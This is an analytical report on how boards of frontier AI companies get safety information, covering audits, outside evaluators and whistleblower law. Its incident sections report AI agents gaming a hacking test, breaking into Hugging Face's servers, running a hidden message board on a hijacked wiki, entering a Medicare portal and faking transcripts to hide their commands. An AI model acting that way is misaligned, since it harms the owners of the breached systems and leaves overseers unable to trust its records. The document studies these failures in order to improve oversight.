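- Structural information includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. Sharing it carries little risk, but it shows only what the company intends.
- Procedural information describes how staff run tests and controls. METR used it to review OpenAI's method for checking whether outsiders could retrain one of its open models for dangerous purposes, without handling the model. An attacker could use the same documents to get round the company's defences.
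- Operational information comes from interviews and incident records. Auditors need it to learn whether staff follow the written procedures, but it can expose weaknesses and embarrass people.
- Technical information includes raw test results, system logs and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Without it, auditors can say almost nothing first-hand about the model. A thief who got the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

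Companies can limit access by giving general auditors the policies and letting only technical auditors see raw results, in a "clean room" where computers have no outside connection, copying is disabled and software records every action. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Some risk of leaks remains, but many researchers already handle this material, so admitting a few more people under closer supervision should add little risk.

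Auditors who see enough evidence can give "reasonable assurance" that a control works. Those who don't should give only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not examine. A director who knows the difference can tell from the wording when management may have withheld evidence.

### One year's audits at an invented company

Pellworth is an invented AI company that releases a model at the end of every April, August and December. Its head of audit manages three auditors, who each have 140 days a year for audits after leave, training and planning. The audit unit can also buy 100 days of work from outside specialists, for a total of 520 days. The board's safety committee approves this plan before the year begins.

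| When | What the auditors check | Who does it | Records they use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Whether the hacking tests are hard and thorough enough to reveal danger | Two auditors and an outside testing specialist | Test scripts, full transcripts, interviews with testers | 100 |
| April, August and December | Whether staff ran every required test on the version due for release, and reported the results correctly | Two auditors | Computer logs, transcripts, draft board papers | 90 |
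| May and June | Whether somebody could steal the model | Two auditors and a security firm | Access logs, staff permissions, a staged break-in | 80 |
| July and August | How executives decided to release the April model | One auditor | Minutes, messages, objections from staff | 40 |
| September and October | Whether staff can detect and stop misuse | Two auditors and an outside specialist | Alerts, incident records, an emergency drill | 80 |
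| November | Whether managers fixed the problems from earlier audits | Two auditors | Repaired systems and new test results | 30 |
| Any time | Incidents and other surprises | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | 100 |

The hacking audit takes 100 days, as long as a similar audit in the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues. Pellworth can afford only one audit this thorough a year, so its biological tests get only the shorter check before each release. The committee chose hacking for the full audit because the danger there was rising fastest, though another committee might reasonably have chosen differently.

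Each release check takes two auditors three weeks. They first compare the computer logs with the list of tests that the safety framework requires. Next they calculate a digital fingerprint for both the model that staff tested and the model about to ship. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so if the two codes differ, staff tested a different version. The auditors then read some of the transcripts and compare the results with the draft paper for the board.

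Auditors can't read every test transcript. Suppose staff ran 400 tests and misreported 20 of the results. If the auditors read 30 transcripts at random, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one misreported result. If staff misreported only one result, the chance is 7.5%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing habitually careless reporting but poor at catching a single lie. The auditors should also check results close to the danger threshold, where a small change matters most.

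In April the committee receives this finding:

> This finding is high priority. Management reports that the model due for release on 30 April solved 9 hacking tasks, below our danger threshold of 14. But staff ran only 34 of the 40 required tasks, leaving out the six longest because they ran short of time. If the model can solve all six, its score would be 15. The draft board paper does not mention the missing tasks. We recommend that staff run the missing tasks before release, which would take nine days. The head of research agrees to run them but wants to release the model first, because a delay would break a promise to a customer. We saw all the logs and have reasonable assurance that these figures are correct. The committee needs to decide by 24 April.

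A director can see that nine plus six exceeds the threshold of 14 without understanding hacking. Directors also learn from the finding about a disagreement and a commercial promise that management might have left out of a slide. But the finding doesn't establish whether 14 is a sensible threshold. The longer audit from January to March is meant to address that, though even specialists may disagree about the answer.

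Directors could also receive too many findings. If every audit produced ten, Pellworth's committee would have to read dozens a year in addition to management's reports. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue" and recommends that internal and outside reviewers use the same terms and combine their reports where they can. The head of audit can also rank the findings, but this gives the head some of management's power to filter what directors see. Directors could reduce the risk of filtering by occasionally picking a low-priority finding and asking to see all the evidence behind it.

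Audits may also make researchers less candid. A comment that a model would probably have succeeded with another week of work is valuable to a board, but a nervous researcher can easily omit it. Pellworth could promise not to use doubts in test notes against the people who wrote them, but it would have to keep that promise for some time before staff believed it.

### Which companies have internal auditors

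OpenAI has started an internal audit function since Schuett wrote his article. Its job advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, online by July 2026, describes a team creating internal audit "from the ground up". The auditor would examine system logs and code, and the job covers model governance and human oversight of AI. OpenAI has also advertised for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, a similar job covering finance and legal compliance.

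This is a real step, but the advertisements leave the main questions unanswered. OpenAI lists both jobs under its finance department, and neither advertisement mentions the Safety and Security Committee or tests for dangerous capabilities. The advertisements say that reports will go to executives, regulators and the board, but they don't explain who appoints or can dismiss the head of audit.

Anthropic also has a head of internal audit. A job advertisement from early 2026 or before, *Head of IT SOX* (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act), describes a role working under that person on the computer controls behind the company's accounts. The advertisement does not mention safety tests.

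Stock exchange rules may explain some of this activity. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function overseen by the audit committee, while Nasdaq does not, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are listed on Nasdaq. Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013) explains that companies newly listed on the New York exchange have a year to comply. After that, the auditors must continually assess how the company manages its risks. That requirement is broad enough to include dangerous models, but a company could comply with auditors who look mainly at its finances.

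Companies commit to little more in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score for internal audit, 50%, because its framework is subject to review by the company's independent auditors. It was unclear whether those auditors would judge the risks or only check procedures. Anthropic and G42 scored 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%, and the other seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0%.

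### Cheaper measures

A board could hire two or three technical staff of its own to read test reports in full, answer directors' questions and suggest what to ask next. This would help most when information reaches the board but nobody there can interpret it. "Board 3.0" (2019), by the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, proposed something similar for public companies: some directors would have their own office of analysts to help them examine management's strategy. The proposal was not about AI safety, and no frontier AI company is known to have such an office.

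The OpenAI Foundation could probably set up a technical staff for the board most easily, because it is a separate organisation and could employ the staff itself. Good candidates would be hard to recruit, since AI companies pay their best researchers very large sums. The staff might also hope to return to one of those companies, perhaps the one they were checking. Colleagues may be guarded with someone who works for the board, but read access to the test logs would make the staff less dependent on what they were told.

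Private meetings between the board and safety leads require almost no resources. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends such sessions for the head of audit, and New York Stock Exchange listing rules require the audit committee to meet internal auditors separately, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), a legal guide. The NYSE and Nasdaq also require outside directors to meet regularly without managers. None of these rules entitles a safety researcher to attend such a meeting, and no frontier AI company has publicly promised regular private meetings between its board and safety researchers.

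The meetings need a fixed schedule, so that an invitation does not alert the chief executive. Directors could meet the head of safety every quarter, along with a different junior researcher each time. Safety staff still depend on management for pay and promotion, so some will hold back. Others may exaggerate a problem to win an argument with colleagues. Directors should check what they hear against the records and give management a chance to answer before acting.

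Chief risk officers in finance commonly report to directors. American rules require those at large banks to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The IIA accepts this arrangement but warns that people who support and challenge managers are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Their advice becomes part of management's decisions, and they may be reluctant to criticise a decision they helped make.

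Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's scaling policy and also approves decisions about training and releasing models. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having this post, while eight of the twelve companies scored zero on risk officers. But the researchers could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic could separate the two roles by letting the chief executive decide and having the officer send the board a written opinion before each decision.

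A register of tests would help directors learn what evidence exists. Software could add an entry whenever staff start a test on the company's computers, recording the date, model version, test name and location of the full results. Any deletion would leave a trace. The register would not need to contain the results, so a leak would do less harm and researchers could still write freely in their own notes.

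Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before the first patient joined, which makes it harder for a company to hide a trial that went badly. There seems to be no detailed proposal for a similar register that directors of AI companies could consult. Gomez and colleagues come closest, with a list of evidence that auditors should request, including unedited reports from staff who attack the model to find weaknesses. They also suggest checking whether any release went ahead despite a written safety concern.

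An AI company may run thousands of automated tests a day, so directors could not read the register themselves. An auditor or one of the board's own staff would compare it with management's reports and ask about anything missing. The company would need to define a test broadly, because staff might otherwise avoid the register by trying out a dangerous request informally and never calling it a test.

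Of these measures, OpenAI has most clearly adopted technical training, since Kolter and Christiano, who both have it, sit on its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano previously worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq already have a similar requirement for financial knowledge. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be able to understand financial statements, although the New York exchange lets members learn soon after joining, and at least one member must have deeper financial experience. Neither exchange has an equivalent rule on AI for directors who oversee dangerous models.

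An expert director can notice that four days is too short for a test, or that a model's score looks suspiciously low. But few part-time directors have time to read raw logs. Experts in frontier AI also tend to have worked for the companies, advised them or trained their researchers, so a board that wants both expertise and independence will have few people to choose from.

### What these measures would have caught in 2023

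OpenAI's old board is a rough test case for these ideas. Schuett finds it hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed there. Using testimony that has emerged since he wrote, we can make some guesses about individual episodes.

| Episode | Most likely to have helped | Unlikely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Regular private meetings; a risk officer with a duty to announce launches | Technical training |
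| Claim that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features | A register that also listed approvals | Technical training |
| Unapproved GPT-4 test in India | Regular private meetings; an audit of how partners used the model | A register of OpenAI's own tests |
| Ownership of the Startup Fund | An ordinary audit of conflicts of interest | All the technical measures |
| Claim that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review | An audit before release; a register that also listed approvals | Technical training |

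Technical training would have helped the directors little, because their main problem was that nobody told them things, and these facts were easy to understand. The old board included a first-rate AI researcher, Sutskever, who presumably knew that the company was about to launch ChatGPT, but Toner still learned of it from Twitter. A director who works for the company may not realise that the other directors have not heard, or may leave it to the chief executive to tell them.

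The register of tests also helps less than economic theory might suggest, because two of the disputes were about approvals and Microsoft ran the test in India. OpenAI would have needed a wider register that listed every approval or refusal and every outside organisation that held a copy of an unreleased model. Even a wider register would have depended on Microsoft reporting what it did with its copy.

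The directors might have learned about the India test, perhaps earlier, if they had held private meetings with staff, since an employee was willing to mention it to McCauley in a corridor. They did not need anyone's permission to hold such meetings, so they were partly responsible for not learning more, although Altman could have made the meetings awkward for staff who attended.

Auditors routinely check claims like the one about the lawyers' supposed advice on Turbo. An auditor would have asked for the advice in writing and, if none existed, asked the lawyer. According to Hagey, Murati did roughly this herself. But an auditor would have had a duty to tell the directors what the lawyer answered, while Murati had to decide whether to risk her career by telling them.

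Finding out who owned the Startup Fund required no AI expertise. Both stock exchanges require an independent group of directors to review deals between a listed company and its insiders, and an auditor preparing for such a review would have asked who owned the fund. OpenAI was not listed, so the requirement did not apply. It also had only a few hundred employees in 2022, and companies that size rarely have an internal audit unit. The cheaper measures were a more realistic substitute for internal audit then than they would be now.

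Information that arrives early enough to hold back a single release may matter more today than in 2023. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance that OpenAI's current board will dramatically remove the chief executive again.

This comparison overstates the value of the private meetings and the wider register, since it is easy to design a remedy for a failure that has already happened. In all five episodes somebody at OpenAI knew the important fact, but neither measure would reveal a danger that nobody had looked for. To find such a danger, directors would need auditors or technical staff who could spot a missing test and insist that somebody run it.

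## Outside evaluators and protected reporting by employees

Internal auditors and a board's own researchers work inside the company, so management can make their jobs easier or harder. Directors can also learn from outside organisations that examine the company's work, and from employees who take a concern past their managers. OpenAI's directors had reason to want both sources in 2026, when the company's agents got into other organisations' computer systems and some of those affected heard about it only months later.

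### A review of whether the company follows its own rules

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent body check whether an AI company does what its safety framework promises. The people who carry out the framework know whether it does, but the board, senior managers and most other employees may not. The review covers only compliance, not whether the framework is good enough.

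The proposal, published in May 2025, offers companies three levels of ambition. The Big Four are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What they see | Organisation charts and published documents | Also internal reports, and interviews with staff | Also evidence of daily practice, monitoring systems and code |
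| How they judge | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for some | A public summary, with detailed results for some |
| What a breach delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in key areas |
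| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Directors would learn very little from the minimalist version of the review. A reviewer who reads only organisation charts can confirm that a safety committee exists, but not whether it receives any information. Interviews make the biggest difference and are probably cheaper than access to code. Pairing an accounting firm with model testers also makes sense, since accountants are good at following a paper trail and testers can judge whether a test was done well.

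Homewood and colleagues expect that "the company or reviewer" will give the board and management a detailed report. Directors should care which one delivers it, because management can soften the report before passing it on. A contract could instead require the reviewer to send the same text to both on the same day. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could get a similar report, and employees could read a lightly edited copy under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing it with employees would also help directors, because someone who was present for the events it describes may notice a mistake.

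Reviews can draw out problems that staff have never mentioned to senior managers. But Homewood and colleagues also list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle. Employees might fear being identified. If only three people knew that a team had skipped a test and the report mentions it, management can guess who talked. Employees may also be unsure what they are allowed to tell an outsider and decide that silence is safer. To protect their sources, reviewers could interview many people, including some with nothing to report, and look for documents that prove the same point without a witness.

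The proposal also describes other risks. Reviewers may leak secrets, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties of all kinds. Companies can reduce that risk with the same clean rooms and access logs they would use for internal auditors. A mistaken review could also give directors false confidence.

Anthropic and G42 had already promised compliance reviews when the proposal came out. The need for outside scrutiny became most obvious a year later at OpenAI, which neither promise covered.

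### Who knew about OpenAI's incidents, and when

Three incidents in 2026 involved unreleased agents that OpenAI was training or testing. In the first, agents trying to cheat on a hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the second, agents took over a mostly inactive German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating. In the third, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

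The Hugging Face dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The wiki dates come from *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The Medicare dates come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

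| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did, and when | Warning signs from May; break-in 11–13 July | May and June | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI staff knew | Warning signs by about 26 May; their link to the break-in on 20 July | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed staff; exact date not public | By 12 August |
| OpenAI's top executives knew | By 21 July; exact date not public | Before 4 September, according to unnamed staff; exact date not public | Not public |
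| The board or its safety committee knew | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Outsiders knew | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July and learned on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Two researchers, late August; European Commission, date not public | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; staff read it on 11 September |
| The public knew | 21 July | 4 September | By 24 September |

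The fourth row matters most for the directors' position, and it is blank in all three cases. OpenAI says that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) provides independent oversight and that the company's repairs went through its usual safety governance, but it gives no dates for either. The committee may have known about everything within hours or learned about the wiki from the press.

Staff had early warnings before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were passing messages, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and they shut it down. The tests resumed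 on 7 July, agents were back on the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's researchers therefore knew some of what their agents were doing. Nobody there seems to have known about the break-in until 20 July, but several people had each seen part of what led to it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that the message board existed or why it mattered, so even an honest report from them to the directors on 6 July would have left out the most important fact.

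OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who must join the response and who can halt a test. The published outline includes no severity level at which someone must tell the board.

The wiki is a different kind of failure, if the unnamed employees are right. They told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. In Nolan's account, the employees accused executives, not lawyers, so both statements could be true. OpenAI did not disclose when it had learned of the wiki. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), the public found out because two researchers searched the open web and came across more than 15,000 edits.

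After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether there were similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious ones within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. European officials may therefore have known about the wiki before OpenAI's directors did, though outsiders cannot tell.

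In the Australian case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency for another 29 days. It then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first and later accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. Waiting for complete facts is a respectable reason for delay. OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

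Bot Mutiny, a blog, also cites a *Guardian* report that Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may have known and kept quiet, or his security team's finding may still not have reached him several weeks later. The second would be less damning for Altman, but it would be more worrying for the board because it mostly hears about such things through him.

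By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. On 16 October it disclosed four further incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of these critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. California's attorney general has served the company with an investigative subpoena, so state officials may eventually establish some of the missing dates.

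### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to its offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the terms of the investigation.

The first visit lasted two days, from 29 to 31 July. The three researchers then wrote a report for OpenAI that questioned how the company had compiled its data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In a second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. That was far too much for them to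 read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI also decided what the outside evaluators could investigate. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

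Nolan reported that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, an article urging Congress to act, the commentator Brad Carson (2026), whose organisation campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the review took place at OpenAI's discretion and "on its timeline". Six days is short, but the exclusions probably mattered more to a director. With six months and the same scope, the researchers still could not have investigated why staff who saw warning signs in May did not get anybody senior to act, and the only account of who knew what comes from OpenAI itself.

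OpenAI's directors needed both a technical review and a compliance review. In the compliance-review proposal's terms, METR and Redwood had excellent technical information, so they could describe what the agents did in great detail, but they had almost no information about procedure. A compliance reviewer with staff interviews and incident records might have found out where the warnings stopped, perhaps without reading any transcripts.

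OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although a private report to the company contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. That is a useful safeguard because readers at least know whether the reviewers object to a gap. But OpenAI has fuller findings than the public, and it is not publicly known whether the SSC received them or only managers did.

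METR takes no payment for such assessments, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But even an unpaid reviewer can have a reason to be lenient, because it depends on companies to invite it. METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing outside reviews in future. They admit that this affected their judgement while drafting and negotiating the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

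Still, the arrangement had strengths. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more data, and they found the company "very forthcoming". They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the cases they saw were minor, but an auditor or director who relies on transcripts will need a second record that the agents cannot alter.

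### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Carson writes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed to the same. Nolan reports that Anthropic said it would let outsiders such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models.

If the companies mean it, employee-like access would be a large improvement on six days. An employee can ask a colleague what happened, read old messages and notice a problem while it is still small. An evaluator with that kind of access might have heard about the message board in May. But "employee-like" does not define the main terms, including whether evaluators can choose their own questions, publish without the company's consent or go directly to the board.

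There is little public evidence that either company has kept its promise. As of early December, neither seems to have announced who the evaluators are, when they start or what they may publish. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni within about three weeks of Altman's promise. In their letter, they said they feared the company would use this as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR, though nothing public shows that it has.

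The dismissals could make the promise less effective even if OpenAI keeps it. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so other employees may tell evaluators less after his dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

Carson wants the law to guarantee outside evaluators continuing access, alongside government examiners, and to require companies to report incidents and preserve the logs. One argument for guaranteed access is that it would keep a harsh report from losing the whole field its access, which METR worries about. A company might still pick the most lenient evaluator, so someone else would have to make or at least approve the choice. A legal duty would also bring more outsiders close to valuable secrets, and some companies would probably provide only what the law required.

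### The Right to Warn letter and company policies

Outsiders who visit a company depend on insiders to tell them where to look. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The named signatories included Kokotajlo and Hilton, who both later described the unapproved GPT-4 test in India.

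They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower law would not help much, because it mostly protects people who report a crime or another breach of the law, and many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away money somebody has already earned because of such criticism.
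- It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The second principle would help directors most, because staff could warn the board without going through a manager. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because staff could disagree in good faith about whether other routes had failed, and nobody can take back a published secret. But without it, a company can ignore every internal warning with little risk that the public will hear of one.

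No frontier AI company is known to have accepted all four principles. OpenAI had already dropped the clause that threatened former employees' equity, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's quarterly update to its board on alleged breaches is closer to the second principle, although it comes from the company rather than the person who complained.

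A policy does not ensure that anyone acts on a warning. According to a *New York Times* article republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the 2026 incidents to warn that security around the company's models was inadequate. The executives reportedly ignored them and said tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

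These employees were willing to write to the people in charge, so they needed a second recipient rather than an anonymous hotline. If a copy had gone automatically to the SSC, the directors could have asked the executives for a written answer, and somebody would have had to defend a decision to ignore the warning. It is not public whether any director saw the emails.

### Whom the law allows employees to tell

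Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer whom Nolan quotes, explained after OpenAI's dismissals that California law protects whistleblowers only if they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, and not if they go to a private group or the press.

California's SB 53 gives more specific protection to AI employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion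 in damage in a single incident.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report inside their organisation or to the authorities, and the Commission's AI Office accepts such reports anonymously. It also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive works through the laws of member states, so it may offer little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

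Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. It would protect employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress, or within the company. It would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

| Recipient | California's SB 53 | European Union | Proposed federal act |
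|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Yes | Yes, through the company's reporting channel | Yes |
| A director | Probably, as a person with authority over the employee | Yes, if the company's channel leads to the board | Probably |
| Government | State attorney general and federal authorities | National authorities and EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
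| A private safety organisation | No | Not in itself | No |
| The press or the public | No | Only in certain circumstances | No |

The second row includes "probably" because the statute doesn't name directors. Directors have final authority over everyone in the company, so a court would most likely treat them as lawful recipients. But Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him for sharing a security memo with directors, and naming them in the statute would reassure employees who are nervous about doing the same.

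The thresholds for protection may matter more than the list of people who can receive a report. Suppose the person who noticed OpenAI's message board in May was an engineer who kept software servers running. SB 53 might not cover her, since assessing safety risks was not her job. Even if it did, an agent leaving notes for other agents was strange but hardly a specific and substantial danger to more than 50 people. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but only if they suspect a violation of the law. She could probably have reported the message board without trouble, because companies rarely punish staff for filing a bug report. But if her manager had told her to drop it, these laws would have given her little support for going further.

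### Whether to protect reports to private safety groups

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect reports to outside safety organisations. Nolan quotes no reasons for this view, but there are several good ones. A private group has no legal duty to keep what it hears secret, and it may have donors with interests of their own or staff who hope to work for a rival company. Anybody can start a safety organisation, so a law that protected reports to all of them would come close to protecting reports to anyone. Companies might respond by telling their own researchers less, which would widen the information gap inside the company.

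One argument for widening the law is that an attorney general's office may take weeks to find somebody who can judge whether an odd pattern in an agent's behaviour matters, while METR could often tell within a day. Researchers at AI companies also already work with groups like METR. Korbak and Balesni shared material with outsiders as part of their jobs, and an honest mistake about the limits of their permission could end the career of somebody in their position. In the case of the German wiki, the government did nothing to inform the American public, and the employees who knew reportedly felt pressure to stay silent.

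*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and legal "safe harbours" for outside evaluators. A safe harbour protects outsiders who test a model in good faith, for example from a lawsuit over breaking the company's terms of use. It would not protect an employee who gave them an internal document. Korbak's situation could remain unresolved even if both protections were fully in place.

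As a middle course, the government could approve a short list of private organisations to receive employees' reports. British law already names the bodies to which workers can report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and although most are regulators, one is the NSPCC, a children's charity. The government could require approved AI evaluators to vet their staff, store documents securely and accept penalties for leaks. This would answer most of the objections about secrecy, but an administration that disliked a particular evaluator could leave it off the list.

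Widening the law could also leave directors uninformed, because an employee's warning to METR may never reach the board unless METR passes it on. The law could require an approved organisation to tell the company's independent directors at once, unless the complaint is about them.

### Getting the findings to the directors

SB 53 makes companies share employees' reports with directors quarterly, which is too slow for incidents like those of 2026. If an employee had filed a report on 26 May, the day after a quarterly update, the directors might not have seen it until late August. By then the agents would have attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have disclosed the attack, and METR would have finished its investigation. OpenAI could send urgent reports to the chair of the SSC on the day they arrive and keep the quarterly update for the rest.

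The board can get outside reviews without a new law. The SSC can already demand information from the company's leaders, so it could ask for METR's private reports and the records of who learned about each incident. It could also insist that future evaluators send their findings to it directly and meet it without managers present. Better still, the committee could choose the evaluator and set the scope. If directors had set the scope last July, they would probably have asked why the warnings in May led to no action, a question managers had an obvious reason to leave out.
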